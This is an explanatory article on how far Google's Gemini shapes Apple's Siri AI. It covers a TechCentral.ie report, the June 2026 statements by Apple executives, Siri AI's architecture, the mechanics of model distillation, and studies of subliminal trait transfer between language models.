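# The report that Google's Gemini is not built directly into Apple's Siri AI

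## The August 2026 report and the names in it

Siri AI is Apple's rebuilt version of its voice assistant, Siri. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 and released it in beta in September. It runs on a family of AI models that Apple made with help from Google, which uses the name Gemini for both its own AI models and its assistant. Journalists have disagreed ever since about how much of Siri AI is Google's.

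On 10 August 2026, the Irish technology news site TechCentral.ie published a short item titled *Gemini technology won't be directly built into Siri AI*. It reported that Siri AI uses Apple's own models and that Apple has embedded no Gemini software or Google search function in the assistant. According to the item, Google's part is limited to the development of the underlying models and to training methods, which included using the outputs of advanced Gemini models to improve Apple's models. Apple then developed and optimised the final models itself.

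But the article also describes Google doing more than helping with model development. According to the article, simple tasks run on the user's own device and more complex ones in Apple's cloud, but the most computationally intensive tasks can use Google infrastructure. The headline is also broader than the text, because "Gemini technology" would naturally include the Gemini outputs that Apple trained on. The claim depends heavily on the words "directly built into", which TechCentral.ie did not define.

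### Where the report came from

TechCentral.ie credited the item to Emerce, a Dutch outlet that covers digital business. The item attributes several positions to Apple but quotes nobody, names no executive and gives no date or occasion for Apple's statements.

Nearly everything in the August report had been public for two months. On 8 June, Apple held a technical talk for the press after the opening presentation of its annual developer conference (WWDC). MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) covered the talk in detail the next day. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, denied that Siri AI contained Google's assistant code or relied on Google Search. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, explained that the company had refined four of its five new models using Gemini outputs. TechCentral.ie introduced this training with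 the phrase "as has now become clear", though Subramanya had already described it to reporters in June.

Apple had already described the division of work between the device, its own cloud and Google's cloud in June, in an article about the new models on its machine-learning research site. The German site MacTechNews also reported on the same talk in *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* (2026), and Robert, a contributor to the Dutch site MacFreak, quoted Federighi's explanation for Dutch readers.

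Nothing in the TechCentral.ie article indicates that Apple said anything new in August. Apple had promised a technical report on the models for later in the summer, which would have been a natural occasion for new detail, but the article doesn't mention one. Only its last paragraph has no obvious June counterpart. That paragraph attributes to Apple a distinction between the technology behind a model, part of which Google supplies, and the user experience, for which Apple alone is responsible. Siri therefore counts as Apple's own product, not as Gemini behind a new interface. MacTechNews had used a very similar subheading on 9 June, that Siri AI is not Gemini with a new label, to summarise the talk in its own words. The August wording may well be a journalist's paraphrase that was later presented as a statement by Apple, although a remark to Emerce that no other outlet reported would also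 explain it.

Most likely, Emerce wrote up the June material late and TechCentral.ie passed it on in English. If so, the article's claims rest entirely on the June statements. TechCentral.ie wrote that Apple developed "part of" its models together with Google, whereas Apple described all five as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Apple's version deserves more trust on this point, because the company was reassuring customers about Google's role, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) shows, and had no reason to exaggerate it.

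### The assistant and the models behind it

Siri AI is the product that users talk or type to. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second go with the help of Google and Nvidia* (2026), it can carry out actions across the system, read what is on the screen, and draw on the user's messages, emails and photos. It also has its own app, which syncs conversations across the user's devices.

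Apple Intelligence is the name for all the AI features in Apple's operating systems, including Siri AI, photo editing and image generation. Francisco Jeronimo, an analyst at the consultancy IDC quoted by Michigan Public (2026), thinks Apple wants AI to "disappear into the operating system" so that chatting with an AI is not the point. As a side effect, users see very little of which component does what.

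The Apple Foundation Models, or AFM, process language and images for these features. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad material and uses for many tasks, instead of building a separate model for each. Siri AI uses models from the third generation, AFM 3, which has five models. Some run on the device, and others run on servers under Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling AI requests without storing them or letting anyone, including Apple staff, read them.

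An assistant consists of a model and the software around it. Suppose someone asks Siri AI when their sister's flight lands. A program that Apple calls the System Orchestrator routes the request to one of the models, depending on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs. An index of the user's content supplies the message with the flight number. The model interprets the question and composes the reply. The orchestrator and the index are ordinary software, which engineers write line by line. Apple could replace the model and keep both, or keep the model and write a new assistant around it.

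A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, rather than code written line by line. The weights determine its output for a given input. The smallest AFM 3 model has about 3 billion of them. A language model turns the words of a request into numbers, then combines those with its weights through many multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

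Training sets a model's weights. They start as more or less random numbers, so the model's output is gibberish at first. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and with rewards for responses that meet some standard. The good answers can come from people or from another AI model. Apple's use of Gemini outputs is this kind of training.

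Inference happens after training, each time somebody uses the model. The weights no longer change, and the computer only runs the calculation on a new request.

Training and inference can happen in different places, at different times and on computers with different owners. A company can train a model in one firm's data centre and run it in another's, or copy the finished weights onto a phone, where the model will work without a network connection. "Google helped to make this model" and "Google's computers process my question" are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one is of little use in judging the other.

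### Timeline

- 12 January 2026. Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement, which Google (2026) posted on its blog. It put Gemini models and Google's cloud technology at the base of the next Apple Foundation Models and promised a more personalised Siri within the year.
- 8 June 2026. Apple presented Siri AI and the new models at WWDC and held the press talk the same day. Presenters said that American customers would get Siri AI first, in English and later in the year. Michigan Public reported that the European Union and China would have to wait because of regulation.
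- 10 August 2026. TechCentral.ie published its report. In the same month iPhone users could try the new Siri voice in a beta of Apple's software.
- September 2026. Apple released Siri AI, still with the beta label.

By late October, outsiders were examining the finished software. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, ran tests on a Mac with macOS 27, the operating system version that includes one of the new models. Apple had still not published a model card, a document describing what a model is and how it was developed, for that model. Anyone judging the August report has to rely mainly on Apple's June statements and on what testers can measure from outside.

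### Four meanings of "built in"

The June coverage already contained the disagreement. On the day of the announcement, MacRumors ran the headline *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*. A day later, the same site reported that Apple's models contained "none" of the Gemini assistant. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, wrote that the new Siri "runs on a custom Gemini model", which appears to directly contradict what TechCentral.ie reported in August. Lovejoy (2026) made both claims in one headline, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*.

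These writers relied on much the same facts but had different parts of Siri AI in mind. "Built in" can refer to at least four things.

- Google's assistant software is inside. Siri AI would then contain program code from the Gemini assistant, the app and phone assistant that Google offers under its own name. This is what people usually mean when they call a product a relabelled version of another. TechCentral.ie reported that no such software is embedded, in line with Federighi's denial in June.

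- A Gemini model is inside. When somebody asks Siri AI a question, the weights that produce the answer would be ones that Google trained, either unchanged or adapted for Apple. All the software around them could still be Apple's. Plenty of companies sell apps of their own that work this way, with a Gemini model rented from Google underneath. TechCentral.ie was more guarded here, writing only that Siri AI does not "simply" run on "Google's own Gemini model", and an adapted Gemini model would fit that sentence. Jason Cross of Macworld, whose analysis 9to5Mac summarised, concluded that four of Apple's five models are custom versions of Gemini and that the fifth is essentially Google's standard model. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter by looking. Simon left the model files on his Mac unopened because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering.

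- A Gemini model was used in training. Google's model would have produced answers while Apple was still making its own, and Apple would have adjusted its weights to learn from them. The influence could run deep, since it would shape how Apple's model responds to everything. But the Gemini model would have finished its work before any customer asked a question, and no request would need to reach it. TechCentral.ie reported this as fact, and Subramanya had said it of four of the models.

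- Google's computers do the work. Some requests would travel to a Google data centre and the inference would happen there, whoever had made the model. Google rents out servers to businesses that run software of every kind on them, so a model with no trace of Gemini could run in a Google building, and a Gemini model could run in one of Apple's. People who worry about privacy are mostly worried about this, because it is the one case of the four in which the user's own words necessarily end up on Google's premises. TechCentral.ie allowed for it in the heaviest tasks. Apple's article names the model concerned: AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable of the five, runs on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud, under protections that Apple says are the same as on its own servers.

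## The Gemini assistant and the Gemini models

Google introduced Gemini in December 2023 as a family of AI models. Two months later, it renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini as well. The chatbot has since grown into a phone assistant that is replacing Google Assistant. OpenAI uses separate names for its assistant, ChatGPT, and its GPT models, as Apple does for Siri and the Apple Foundation Models. Because Google uses one name for both, "Siri uses Gemini" can mean that Google's app answers the question, or only that a Google model was involved in some way.

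Even careful coverage of Apple's plans used "Gemini" for both the models and the assistant. Three days before WWDC, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a "Gemini-based model" would power Siri in iOS 27, this year's iPhone software. The next paragraph listed Gemini among the chatbots that people could choose in place of Apple's own features. Both statements can be true only if the first refers to a model and the second to Google's assistant. Tom's Guide's *Beyond ChatGPT* explained that the optional add-on would use "the actual Gemini service" and was unrelated to Apple's deal for models. After the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison wrote of "Private Cloud Compute Gemini models", a phrase that combines the names of Apple's server system and Google's model family.

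AppleMagazine reported that software developers can also call Google's cloud-hosted Gemini models through Apple's Foundation Models framework, a toolkit for adding AI to apps. An iPhone app can therefore send its users' questions to a Gemini model without involving Siri AI.

### What Federighi denied

Apple addressed the confusion at its press talk on 8 June, where Craig Federighi appeared with Amar Subramanya, Siri head Mike Rockwell and software vice president Sebastien Marineau-Mes. The fullest record is 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, which is mostly transcript. MacRumors credited 9to5Mac for its account, and iPhone in Canada's *Everyone Assumed Siri AI Was Just Gemini. Apple’s Craig Federighi Says Otherwise* relied on the same transcript, so the many articles quoting Federighi do not independently confirm his wording.

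The transcript also contains errors. Where Subramanya describes how Apple refines its models, "outwards" from Gemini must be a mistranscription of "outputs". 9to5Mac attributes a remark about Google's cloud to Subramanya, but Tom's Guide, whose editor was in the room, attributes it to Marineau-Mes in *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026). The general sense of the denials is clear enough, but it would be unwise to rely much on any single word.

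Federighi summed up by saying that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none". Taken literally, this refers to Google's older product. But he had begun with the Gemini app, so MacRumors was surely right to put "Gemini Assistant" in its headline. Before the summary, he had made four separate denials, which differ a good deal in how much they exclude.

He started with the Gemini app, and said that none of its client code runs on iOS. Client code is the part of an online service that runs on the user's device, sends questions to a server and displays the replies. His denial rules out the simplest way to make a new Siri, which was to put Apple's design over Google's app. It is also the easiest of his denials for outsiders to check, because Apple ships the code to every customer and enthusiasts examine each release. But it doesn't establish which company's model Siri uses.

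Federighi then said that Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its customers. If so, Siri AI does not run on the models in the Gemini app or those that businesses rent from Google. It could still run on a model that Google built or adapted for Apple alone. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Bloomberg had described Apple's largest model as derived from a specialised version of Gemini. It had about 1.2 trillion parameters, and Google licensed it to Apple for about $1 billion a year. Bloomberg and Federighi can both be right if Google offers that version to nobody else. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* still called it a custom Gemini model after the conference.

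Federighi called the server models "the product of our collaboration with Google". He did not say that no Apple model is a version of Gemini. That would have settled the matter, and Apple had every reason to say it if it was true of all five models. His narrower wording isn't proof either way, but it makes the denial harder to treat as an answer to Bloomberg.

The denial about infrastructure is the easiest to misread. Federighi said that Apple does not use "the infrastructure and means" by which Google deploys models to customers. A business that rents a Gemini model normally sends each question to a Google service, and Google runs the model, manages the machines and returns the answer. According to Federighi, Apple does not work that way. "Infrastructure" has to mean the system that serves Gemini to the public, not the data centres or the hardware in them, because the same audience heard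 minutes later about the model that runs in Google's cloud. Siri requests can therefore still reach a Google building.

Last, Federighi denied that Apple uses Google Search "or anything like that as the foundation of our system". An assistant needs a source besides its model for today's news or a concert date, because a model's weights contain nothing about events after its training. Federighi's statement excludes an assistant that passes questions to Google and rewords the results, but it allows Google Search a smaller role. Google Search has such a role in Visual Intelligence, Apple's feature for asking about whatever the camera sees. According to Apple's *Search & Privacy* (version of 26 October 2026), users of this feature can tap a button to send the picture to Google. Google's privacy policies then apply, although Apple hides the user's internet address.

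Apple doesn't name any outside search company for ordinary questions. It reserves the right to process search information with "trusted third-party service providers", and to send a small random sample of queries to unnamed "search tools" to check the quality of its results. Google could be one of these providers or tools, but Apple doesn't say so, and there is no other evidence that it is.

All four denials concern things Google offers to the public. MacTechNews listed the roles the denials leave for Google: helping to develop and refine the models, providing a quality standard to measure them against, and supplying cloud capacity for the largest ones.

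### What Apple built

Federighi then described the system behind the assistant. Its central component, the System Orchestrator, runs on the device. It chooses a model and can call on four sources of information or action.

The App Toolbox lets Siri AI do things inside apps, such as drafting an email or sharing photos. Developers describe what their apps can do through App Intents, a programming interface that Apple introduced years before its deal with Google. In a question session for developers at WWDC, Apple's engineers explained that an app now has to use one of Apple's predefined templates for actions and content, known as app schemas, to work with Siri AI (Apple, 2026). A language model then matches the user's request to an action. With the earlier Siri, people had to phrase such commands in a fairly fixed form. An app that fits none of the specialised templates can still offer a general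 one, such as search, in which case Siri opens the app at its own search page.

AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reported in November that Siri AI could already do some tasks in a test version of iOS 27.3, but that greater control over Apple's own apps was still months away.

Personal content comes from the Spotlight Semantic Index. Spotlight is Apple's search function, and a semantic index finds items by meaning as well as exact wording, so a search for somewhere to eat can find a message containing only a restaurant's name. Other companies' apps can add their content to the index. Apple's engineers said this content becomes available "to the system alone", which means one app cannot use the index to read another's data.

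Siri AI can use what is on the user's screen as context. Models on the device read the displayed text and images, so someone who has just received a message about a potluck can ask what to bring without copying the message into the question.

The World Knowledge Service, which Federighi said Apple had built over many years, supplies current facts. In its press release for Siri AI, Apple (2026) states that the index and the toolbox "work entirely on device", but the World Knowledge Service can't run entirely on the device because it brings in information from outside.

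Apple's privacy terms for these lookups are also looser than its promise that Private Cloud Compute never stores a request. Apple says that when Siri needs the web, it may send all or part of the request to Apple, which may store it. Apple attaches a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not linked to the user's account, and it may use the queries to improve its search models. Press reports of the talk repeated the Private Cloud Compute promise but did not mention this exception.

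There is good evidence that these parts are Apple's own work. Apple has documented them for outside developers, who have to write code that works with them, and code based on a false description would soon fail. The documentation is better evidence on whether Siri AI is the Gemini assistant under another name than anything Federighi said on stage.

### One request, step by step

The earlier example of the sister's flight shows how these parts work together, assuming she has texted her flight number. Apple demonstrated a very similar request in 2024, for a version of Siri that it then delayed. None of the examples in its June 2026 press release involves a flight, so the steps below combine what Apple has documented with some inference.

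1. The phone turns the speech into text. This step is documented: Federighi said that models on the device handle the understanding of speech.

2. The orchestrator chooses a model. Apple has documented the rule for this choice, but not the result for a request like this one. A short question about a single message looks like work for the phone. Apple has not published where it draws the line, and the user might not notice the difference.

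3. Siri AI works out who "my sister" is. This is an inference from the earlier Siri. In Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a text from February 2026, the company wrote that Siri could use the relationships people enter in their contacts, with "my dad" as the example. The new version probably does the same.

4. The index finds the message. Apple has documented this kind of search. Its examples include finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email and a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message.

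5. Siri AI looks up the flight. The message might give the scheduled time, but only live data would show a delay. Apple has documented that questions about current events go to the World Knowledge Service. It is an inference that the service has live flight data, and that Siri AI would take the number from the message and look it up without a further prompt.

6. A model writes the answer and the phone speaks it. Apple has documented that a model on the device produces the voice.

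Two demonstrations come close to the combination in steps 4 and 5. At the press talk, Rockwell asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri AI collected the answers from separate messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food, and it consulted the World Knowledge Service, Tom's Guide reported. The flight request, however, needs both lookups to answer a single question. In the keynote demonstration, Siri AI did carry out several steps for one request. According to Scientific American, a presenter asked it to plan a party for a World Cup match, and it suggested dishes, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages and drafted an invitation.

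What leaves the phone is less clear. The flight number alone would be enough for the lookup in step 5, but Apple's phrase "your request or a subset of it" would also cover the whole question. If the orchestrator has chosen a model in the cloud, the relevant part of the sister's message, or all of it, must go there too, because a model can only use the text it receives. This is consistent with Apple's statement that the index works entirely on the device, since the index can stay on the phone while a passage it found goes to a server.

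Neither the Gemini assistant nor Google Search is part of this route. But the route doesn't indicate who made the model, since Apple could use a Google model at step 2 without changing the other steps.

Apple seems to have planned for replacements of this kind. In September a code analyst known as pdfu found unannounced programming interfaces in iOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Siri-Unterbau* that one of their uses is to replace the server model behind Siri AI. Apple has not opened these interfaces to the public, and code in an operating system does not always become a feature. Still, they are independent evidence that the assistant and the model are separate parts, a claim that had previously rested on Apple's own descriptions.

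### The contrast with ChatGPT

Since late 2024, Apple has also offered a connection between Siri and ChatGPT, which does send the user's request to another company's product.

Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, dated December 2025, describes how this worked in the earlier Siri. The extension was off until the user enabled it. A request that began with "Ask ChatGPT" then went straight to OpenAI. For any other request, Siri first assessed whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer, and if so asked the user for permission to send the request. Users could turn off this permission prompt. OpenAI received the request, any attachments, an approximate location, and details such as the time zone, country, language and device type, but Apple hid the user's IP address. Siri then displayed ChatGPT's answer.

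If a user had not signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI could not train on the request and could store it only if the law required it. If the user had signed in, OpenAI's own policies applied, and the company could log requests and train on them.

ChatGPT is less closely integrated with Siri AI. According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, users now have to ask for ChatGPT explicitly, and they cannot turn off the confirmation. Mendes, in *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*, tried Siri AI and ChatGPT side by side in a test version of the Siri app in June. Neither had access to the part of the conversation that the other had handled.

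Google helped to make the models that Siri AI itself runs on, whereas OpenAI supplied a finished service outside Siri that iPhone owners never had to use. Apple doesn't send requests to a Google assistant, so users see no permission prompt before one of these models answers and have no Google account to connect. They also have less choice, because they can leave the OpenAI extension off, but no setting removes Gemini's influence from Apple's models.

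The Gemini assistant may yet arrive in Siri AI as ChatGPT did. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Apple had built a general system for such extensions, left it switched off, and discussed access with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes Claude. One of the mechanisms that pdfu found, Model Delegation, lets Claude appear in Siri just as ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). If Apple opened the system to Google, a user who disliked Siri AI's answer could send the same question to Gemini. The first answer would come from a model refined on Gemini's outputs, and only the second from Google's assistant.

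## Training Apple's models on Gemini's outputs

Google's Gemini models influenced Siri AI before its release, while Apple was training its own models. This kind of training is usually called distillation, and it is routine. Developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The most capable models are too large for a phone and expensive to run on a server, but a smaller model can learn a good part of their ability by imitating them.

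Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, trace the method to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues used large models to generate training data for a small one. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues instead trained a small model to reproduce a large model's output probabilities. Developers still use both forms. Apple has not said which it used, and the choice affects how much of Gemini could have ended up in Apple's models.

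### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Suppose a text begins "The weather tomorrow will be" and only three words could come next. The teacher gives "sunny" a probability of 0.7, "warm" 0.2 and "dry" 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The training program needs a single number for how far the student is from the teacher. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

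Here P(x) is the teacher's probability for the word x, Q(x) is the student's, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up over all the words. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every word, and positive otherwise.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the divergence | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.2355 | 0.57 |
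| warm | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.0811 | 0.26 |
| dry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.0693 | 0.17 |

The contributions add up to about 0.085 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The last column comes from a single training step. A model computes a raw score for each word, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a word's score rises slightly, the divergence changes at a rate equal to the student's probability for that word minus the teacher's. For "sunny" that is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so raising its score reduces the divergence. For "warm" and "dry" it is +0.1, so lowering their scores also reduces it. A step of size 1 raises the score of "sunny" by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. The student's probabilities become roughly 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17, and the divergence drops from 0.085 to 0.036.

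In a real model, the training program can change the scores only by changing the weights that produce them. The same weights also produce the model's answers about cooking, tax law and everything else, so training on an answer about the weather slightly changes the model's behaviour on other subjects. This is usually harmless or helpful, but it can also teach the student model things that nobody intended.

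Developers can also swap P and Q in the formula, which gives 0.092 nats in this example. Swift and Psounis explain that when the teacher comes first in the formula, the student tends to cover the whole range of the teacher's answers, at the risk of producing some nonsense. When the student comes first, it tends to produce only a few answers to which the teacher gives high probability, which makes it more accurate but less varied.

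The student can also write the text itself, while the teacher only supplies probabilities for what could have come next at each point. This is called on-policy distillation, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used it in some experiments. Some developers keep only the teacher's few most likely words at each point, because storing a probability for every word in the vocabulary takes a lot of space.

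### Training on text the teacher has written

In the other form of distillation, the teacher generates answers and the student trains on them as it would on any other text, without access to the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher generated "sunny", the program treats "sunny" as the right answer and everything else as wrong. It raises the score of "sunny" by 0.5 and lowers "warm" by 0.3 and "dry" by 0.2, again with a step of size 1.

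One time in ten, though, the teacher writes "dry". The program then raises "dry" by 0.8 and lowers "sunny" by 0.5, which moves the student further from the teacher's probabilities. These errors cancel out if the teacher answers many times and chooses each word as often as its probabilities imply. The average change is then +0.2 for "sunny" and −0.1 for each of the others, the same as the first method achieved in one step. But the teacher normally continues a given text only once or a few times, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

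Text is practical because people can read it, correct it and throw out bad answers before training begins. It also works when the two models divide words into different pieces, whereas matching probabilities requires vocabularies that at least partly correspond. And text is all that most outsiders can get, since, as Swift and Psounis point out, a developer can use only the inputs and outputs of a proprietary teacher model. Ordinary Google customers are in that position, but Apple has a contract with Google to develop models together, so it may well have received more.

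### What Apple has disclosed

The main evidence is one sentence from Amar Subramanya at the press talk in June. According to MacRumors, he said that Apple had trained its models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Frontier models are the most capable models available, so the Gemini models used were presumably among Google's best. MacRumors called Gemini's contribution "distillation-based", which is a fair description, though Subramanya did not use the word in the quoted sentence.

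He was talking about four of the five models. He said only that the fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, was similar in quality to Gemini frontier models, and did not say how Apple and Google made it.

One of the four models, ADM 3 Cloud, generates images. Next-word probabilities would be of little direct use in training it, so Gemini must have supplied something else, perhaps pictures, or descriptions or ratings of pictures. "Outputs" is therefore a broad word, and it could include ratings for the language models too. Developers often have one model grade another's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

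Apple described the training more fully in its June article about the models, but did not mention Gemini's outputs or distillation. It described four stages of training.

1. Pre-training, the initial training on a very large collection of material. Apple said that it had "significantly scaled" this stage on the latest cloud TPUs. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs and rents out through its cloud service.

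2. Specialisation. All the models "shared a common initial foundation" and then diverged to suit their different structures and uses. At this point Apple added abilities such as handling audio, understanding images and working with long texts.

3. Post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) with several rounds of reinforcement learning (training with rewards).

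4. Optimisation for the chips that each model would run on. Apple also compressed the models by storing each weight with less precision, and continued to train them under that restriction so that they would lose little accuracy.

Gemini's outputs would fit most naturally into the third stage. Its answers could serve as the examples in supervised fine-tuning, and Subramanya's word "refined" suggests a late stage. But Apple also lists "synthetic data", meaning data generated by a computer program, among its training material. Apple doesn't say which program generated this data or at which stage it was used, so some of Gemini's text could have gone into pre-training as well.

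Little of this training method was new in 2026. Apple's 2025 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, already described synthetic data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Apple had also trained its first Foundation Models on Google's TPUs in 2024, long before it announced an agreement with Google about Gemini. Companies that rent Google's chips choose what to train on them, so Apple's use of TPUs is evidence of a business relationship with Google but does not show that Apple used a Gemini model.

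Apple said in June that it does not train these models on users' private data or their interactions. If so, Apple did not need anyone's Siri conversations to train them on Gemini's outputs. Apple may be changing this policy for users who opt in. In October, MacRumors found a setting in Apple TV test software that asks users to let Apple use their text and audio interactions with Siri to "improve foundation models".

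### What Apple has not disclosed

Apple has not named the Gemini models it used. Google offered several during the period, and MacStories could only guess which ones Apple used. Knowing this would help outsiders work out which of Gemini's tendencies and mistakes to look for in Siri AI.

Apple has not said which form of distillation it used. Subramanya's sentence fits both, because a model's outputs include its probabilities as well as its text. Simon found a possible clue in his tests of the larger on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced. Its tokenizer, which divides text into pieces, has the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download. With a shared vocabulary, developers can compare a student's probabilities with a teacher's entry by entry. If the Gemini teachers also used that vocabulary, Apple could easily have trained its model to match their probabilities,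 but it would not have had to.

The amount of data is also unknown. A few thousand Gemini answers might affect little beyond the tone and layout of the model's responses, while billions of words could affect almost everything it does.

Finally, Apple has not explained where the common foundation came from, and the phrase is ambiguous. "Foundation" might mean a shared set of weights, or just shared data and methods. The five models differ in size and structure, so they could not all use the same weights unchanged, but developers can enlarge, shrink or rearrange a trained model and then continue training it. If "foundation" means weights, Apple may have trained them from scratch, or Google may have supplied them.

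Apple's article favours the first reading, since Apple wrote that "we" scaled up the pre-training. The joint statement of January 2026 favours the second a little, because it said that Gemini models would be the basis of the next Apple Foundation Models. Those words could describe distillation, but they fit inherited weights more naturally. Simon's discovery also fits the second reading. A language model has weights for each entry in its vocabulary, so anyone who takes over a trained model normally takes over its vocabulary. However, Google publishes Gemma's tokenizer along with the model, and Apple could have adopted it for its own model. Simon calls the tokenizer the one part of Google that he could measure from outside. The tokenizer evidence makes a Google origin somewhat more likely, but it doesn't show that the models share any weights.

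A single paragraph about the starting weights in the technical report that Apple promised would be worth more than all of these inferences.

### Whether a student contains its teacher

Distillation on its own copies no weights. The training program uses the teacher model's outputs to adjust the student model's existing weights. The two models can differ in size and structure, and the student keeps working if the teacher is switched off. In this sense, a model that Apple trained from scratch and refined on Gemini's answers contains no part of Gemini.

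The student model picks up Gemini's behaviour. If Gemini tends to answer in short paragraphs, hedges on medical questions or gets a certain date wrong, a student trained on enough of its answers will tend to do the same. Apple can correct some of this by filtering the answers or training the model further, but the purpose of using Gemini's outputs is to have the student imitate them.

A model can start with another model's weights and also learn from its outputs. Swift and Psounis note that much of the earlier research made the student by removing layers from the teacher, so the student began with copied weights and then learned from the teacher's outputs. In their own experiments such students did badly because they needed more retraining than the budget allowed, but a company with large data centres is less constrained. "Refined using outputs" describes a late step in training and is compatible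 with any starting point.

Research on an effect called subliminal learning gives some reason to think that a model's starting point may still matter even after so much further training.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a preference from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They published the work in *Nature* the following year as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

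1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
2. They give it a few numbers and ask it to continue the sequence. It replies with more numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything else.
4. They train a student on the remaining sequences. The student starts from the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

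The student often names the owl, even though the word never appeared in this training and a person reading the sequences would find only numbers. When Feng and colleagues used about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats, one of their students named the cat 87% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models built on the same base model but not between models built on different ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) restates this result, and three of its authors also worked on the original study.

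There is a mathematical reason for it, at least in a simple case. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that a small change Δ to those weights makes the teacher love owls. The change also slightly affects the teacher's outputs on every other subject, including number sequences. Call that effect JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output moves when each weight moves. A student that takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the measure of distance, changes its own weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

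Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

Because a square cannot be negative, imitating the teacher on any text moves the student in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change made no difference to those outputs. The student therefore picks up part of the change that produced the preference for owls. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because it then has a different J and the teacher is no longer a small step away.

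*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation based on the model's internal structure. Each network has its own more or less accidental links between, say, owls and certain numbers, and only a student model with the same links can connect those numbers to owls.

### How much the starting weights matter

Tang and colleagues found that shared starting weights make an enormous difference but are not necessary, contrary to the paper's conclusion. They tested this more thoroughly than anyone before them, working mainly with Pythia, a set of small open models built for research. Several versions of the 160-million-weight model let them vary the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

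| What teacher and student shared (Pythia) | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain in the last two rows. There were exceptions, including one student that gained 61 points even though it shared neither property with its teacher. In a second family of models, OLMo, the median gain fell from 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model to 2.5 when they shared neither starting weights nor training data.

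In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found no transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model. After training on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo teacher, the Qwen student chose the dog 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. With a Qwen teacher and an OLMo student, the rate went from 11.9% to 13.2%. These models were much larger than the ones Tang and colleagues mostly used, and Blank and colleagues looked at average rates instead of searching many runs for unusual students. The two results are compatible if transfer between unrelated models is real but usually too weak to notice.

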